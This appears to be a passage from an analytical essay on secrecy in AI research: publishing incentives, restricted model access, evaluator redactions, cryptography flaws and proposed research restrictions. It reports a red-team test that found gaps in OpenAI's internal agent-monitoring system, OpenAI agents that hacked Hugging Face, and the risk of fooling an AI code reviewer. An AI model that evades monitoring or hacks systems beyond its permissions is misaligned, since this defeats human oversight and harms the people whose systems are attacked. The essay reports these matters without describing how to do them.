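The last result is surprising, because companies often worry that publishing will help competitors recruit their scientists. Managers may learn from outside interest whose research is worth supporting. Shvadron cites a former employee of Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, who claimed that Google had linked researchers' promotions to outside recognition for a time.

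The size of these effects is uncertain. The estimated increase in the chance of publishing again has a margin of error spanning about 2 to 15 percentage points. Without the journal-issue method, a doubling of follow-on research is associated with an increase of only about half a point. Shvadron suggests that simple comparisons can understate the benefit because academics sometimes avoid building on corporate research, but that would have to account for a very large gap.

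The study also applies only imperfectly to AI. The benefits were larger in new fields, which AI was for much of the past decade, but the main analysis leaves out conference papers, which include much of AI researchers' best work. Every paper in the sample was public, so Shvadron compared papers that attracted more follow-on research with papers that attracted less, and could not observe what would have happened if a company had kept its results secret.

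The study also did not measure what competitors gained. Google and OpenAI both benefited from the huge amount of research that followed Google's transformer paper. A company can therefore gain from publishing and still lose its lead.

### Rapid progress in secret

OpenAI keeps most of its training methods secret and has still made rapid progress. In November 2026 it published a record of its pretraining loss, which measures how badly its base models predict text they haven't seen. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

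Secrecy didn't prevent this improvement, but it may have slowed it. No open laboratory had the same money, chips and staff, so nobody can tell how quickly OpenAI would have improved if it and its competitors had shared their methods. OpenAI can also read everything that others publish. Like the Manhattan Project, it is a closed organization that started from open science, and its success doesn't show what would happen if every laboratory stopped publishing. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement, because the text it used was OpenAI's own code.

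### Models that outsiders can query but not inspect

A researcher who doesn't have a model's weights can usually send it questions and record the answers. That is enough for many studies, but the company that runs the model can change or withdraw it at any time. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a model for writing computer code. Many academic papers had used Codex, and nobody could have repeated their experiments without it. OpenAI then kept it available to researchers through a special program.

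Restricted access also hinders safety research. To learn why a model gives a dangerous answer, scientists usually need to examine the calculations inside it, or change some of them and see what happens. Outsiders who can see only the model's answers may discover that it misbehaves without finding the cause. Several companies release the weights of capable models, so outsiders can do this research on those, but the results may not apply to the strongest closed models, especially if a problem appears only as models become more capable.

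Controlled access can make up for some of the research lost to restrictions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. But a few established evaluators can't replace a large number of academics with different ideas. When engineered mice became easier to obtain, new researchers entered the field and explored a wider range of questions. The same could happen if model weights became easier to obtain.

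Nobody seems to have measured how much AI research is lost to restricted access. One way would be to take models whose weights became public some time after launch, and compare the change in research on them with the change for similar models that stayed closed. Whatever the result, companies would still have reasons to keep weights private, since they can't take them back once people have downloaded them, and a user can remove a model's safeguards.

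### What evaluators may tell the public

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be free to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies worried that the findings would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators working in their offices might take information to a competitor.

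Until at least October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what outside evaluators publish, according to two people cited in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it usually removes secret details and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

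OpenAI uses an AI system to watch its own AI agents for misbehavior, and it has let outside researchers test that system under restrictions. In a test by METR, one of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks looking for gaps in the system. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes deep access to OpenAI's code and internal documents, and interviews with about a dozen staff. According to *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026), the researchers had an escort and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

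METR and Redwood Research wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI on its internal monitoring of AI agents. Their leaders received a 38-page version with OpenAI's redactions, and the public got a brief summary. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) explains that METR had agreed in advance to let OpenAI redact anything it considered confidential or sensitive, and had no independent right to describe what OpenAI removed. The work took place in July and August, so these terms may predate the promises OpenAI made in the autumn.

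The test found several weaknesses, and OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards. OpenAI's staff had already noticed one of the problems. As with the X-ray laser, people inside a closed organization could find mistakes, and two outsiders found more. But METR had not checked the fixes, and nobody outside could check METR's findings in full.

METR's terms have varied widely. The table compares the monitoring test with three other METR investigations: its 2025 evaluation of an OpenAI model; *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models; and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

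| Investigation | The company's control | What METR could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max model, November 2025 | OpenAI had to approve the post | That OpenAI had reviewed and approved it |
| Hacking by OpenAI's agents, August 2026 | OpenAI could redact information | That METR had noted every redaction important to its conclusions |
| OpenAI's monitoring, October 2026 | OpenAI could redact anything it judged confidential or sensitive | METR had no independent right to describe redactions |
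| Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had used this right, and whether the findings depended on what it removed |

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access much like that of its own staff. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto their conclusions. It can still require some redactions, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says some information is kept private because malicious people could use it or because it is commercially sensitive.

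Redactions can matter a great deal even when an evaluator is free to state its conclusions. In its study of Anthropic's research speed, METR found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of METR's team held this view, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 times or 3 times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

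In August Anthropic had already given the public a simplified account, announcing that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

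Without METR, outsiders would not have known about this difference. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them because the redacted details could show competitors how to go faster. The defense is reasonable, but the evidence that would help a competitor is often what readers need to judge the risk. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

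### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

Some AI research produces dangerous results. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models, and they consulted the US government on what to disclose and when. They didn't name the affected algorithms, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their methods.

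The case for secrecy is unusually good here because organizations can protect themselves without knowing how the attack works. They can already switch to newer "post-quantum" standards, which the companies say rely on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Both companies plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Publishing the attack now would help criminals while most of the internet is still vulnerable.

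The secrecy still leaves outsiders unable to assess the danger. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that three US agencies said in a statement on December 2 that they saw no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA, in a separate notice that day, called the discoveries "a significant threat". Readers couldn't reconcile the two. Bitcoin owners don't know whether the weaknesses affect the mathematics that protects their money, and cryptographers can't test the claim that the new standards are safe from the same attack.

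Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed privately, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use, according to The Record. This confirmation is better than the companies' word alone, but it is still the judgment of a few people with privileged access. Rivest's kind of confidence, which comes from years of public attacks on a cipher, won't be possible until someone releases the work.

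The secret may not last long. Two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, and they point out in their statement that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. Keeping the findings secret is useful mainly if organizations replace the old cryptography before a third group finds weaknesses too.

### A proposal to review AI research before publication

Governments could also restrict AI research directly. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026), who had earlier helped draft such an agreement, considers an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. Better algorithms and data can improve AI without more computer chips, so besides limiting chips, the agreement would ban some research and have countries monitor research close to what is banned. Scher leaves open which research to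 ban and asks how countries could check that others are complying.

The proposal lists 28 possible measures, from rewards for whistleblowers to inspectors stationed inside companies. Two would affect ordinary publishing. Researchers doing monitored work would register their plans before starting and submit their results for review before publishing. Officials might use automated classifiers to speed up both steps. Scher's precedents include the Invention Secrecy Act and the American law that makes information on nuclear weapons design secret by default.

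In 1940, Breit's committee reviewed papers on fission and withheld some from publication. Participation was voluntary, and selected physicists could still read the withheld papers. If an AI review gave approved researchers the same access, they could criticize and build on withheld papers, so less follow-on research would be lost.

Review before publication catches only people who intend to publish. Scher thinks secret data centers are the hardest problem, because researchers can test many ideas with very little equipment. About half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two prominent language models, required less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. As AI takes over more of the research, a secret project will also need fewer experts, so fewer people might report it.

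But an idea that works in a small experiment often fails in a large model, and testing it there takes many more chips. Inspectors could check the training code at large, known data centers for new methods, which would make it harder for someone to use a secretly developed method at full scale. Companies would fear for their trade secrets, as they do with evaluators. Scher suggests that an AI reviewer could read the code and report only possible violations, though inspectors would have to make sure nobody could fool it.

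Scher guesses that the restrictions would reduce effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Supporters of a halt want that drop, but harmless or useful research would also be lost, and Scher does not estimate how much. Reviewers would often misjudge where a line of research might lead, and Scher warns that governments could use the restrictions to suppress legitimate work.

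Scientists might also avoid permitted subjects out of caution, as some American scientists with Chinese partners did after the NIH investigations. Criminal penalties for banned AI research could discourage permitted work much more strongly, especially if nobody knew exactly which research was banned.

### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

Companies may restrict access to their best models without any agreement. In November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make the model safe.

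Keeping a model internal would prevent the public from misusing it, but would also prevent customers and academics from finding its faults. Only the company's staff and the evaluators it chose to admit could look for them, and even those evaluators might never use the model. When METR studied research speed at Anthropic, it relied on records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models.

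The company could still use the model to improve its next one, so an internal-only policy might widen the gap between the company and outside researchers without reducing the risk of accidents inside the company. Withholding the model makes sense if the main danger is misuse by customers, but if the danger comes from the model itself, Anthropic is right that the company would also have to limit its own use.

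### Which historical findings apply to AI

The leading AI companies are much larger than most of the secret groups in earlier sections. Scher puts the technical staff of frontier companies in the thousands, so an important result inside one of them could easily reach a hundred qualified readers. The number who see it depends on how strictly the company compartmentalizes its work. Wartime contractors who could share their secrets with approved partners showed no measurable loss of follow-on research, and a large AI company that lets its staff talk freely with each other might do as well.

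The evidence from the First World War applies better to people outside these companies. University researchers who can't read about the best training methods are in a similar position to American biochemists who lost access to German journals. The university researchers probably lose less, because they can still use the models, read the papers the companies do publish and talk to former colleagues who work there.

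Companies can also use AI agents as extra critics, which no wartime project could do, but critics are most useful when they find different mistakes. If 50 independent readers each have a 5 percent chance of spotting a mistake, they will all miss it about 8 percent of the time. If the readers are instead 50 copies of one model, each with the same 5 percent chance but always spotting the same mistakes, they will all miss it 95 percent of the time, as a single copy would. Real copies vary somewhat, so their miss rate should be between these two figures.

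The leading companies' separate discoveries in cryptography suggest that they are also close rivals, so secrecy probably gains them little time against one another. It may work better against criminals or governments that are further behind.

AI could change how long secrets last by speeding up research. According to Brinsa, an Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try far more. Suppose that, without AI, a rival would need 12 months to rediscover a secret method. The table shows what happens if AI doubles the speed of research for both the rival and the company with the secret, or for the company alone.

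| | Time until the rival rediscovers it | Research the company does in that time, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| No speedup | 12 months | 12 months' worth |
| Both groups twice as fast | 6 months | 12 months' worth |
| Only the company twice as fast | 12 months | 24 months' worth |

If both groups speed up, the company keeps the same technical lead, but everyone else has only half as long to prepare. That matters for cryptography, because replacing old systems takes meetings, budgets and engineers' time, which AI may not speed up as much. If only the company speeds up, secrecy becomes more valuable to the company than it would have been in the Cold War. The estimate of three to ten years for Cold War secrets is therefore a poor guide to AI, and could be too long or too short.

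In those Cold War cases, outsiders quickly reproduced ideas that cost little to test but took longer to replace expensive data or equipment. The same may be true of AI. Many AI ideas can be tested with few chips, so they should be hard to keep secret, while the results of very large training runs should be easier to protect.

Secrecy does the least damage to reliability when people can check a result without knowing how it was found. Anyone can multiply two prime numbers to confirm that they are the factors of an RSA key, even if the team that found them keeps its method secret. Similarly, if a company publishes an AI-written proof in a formal language, a program can check every step. Readers still need to confirm that the formal statement matches the company's description of the result, but they don't need to trust the company or know how it trained the AI.

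The wartime graphite error therefore has little relevance to such proofs. The companies could support the claim about cryptography with the same kind of check, by breaking a public test key without explaining how, but even this would tell attackers which algorithm to study.

Outsiders have no comparable way to check claims that a model is safe or that AI has doubled the speed of a company's research. These claims rest on internal records and the judgment of people who may profit from the answer. The officials who heard Teller's predictions about the X-ray laser were in a similar position, because they had to rely on a laboratory that wanted the program to continue.

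A reliable result can also leave other scientists with little to build on. Mathematicians can use a theorem once a computer has checked its proof, but if the method that found the proof is unpublished, they can't use it to prove other theorems. In AI research, secrecy about methods may therefore reduce follow-on work even when it introduces no errors.
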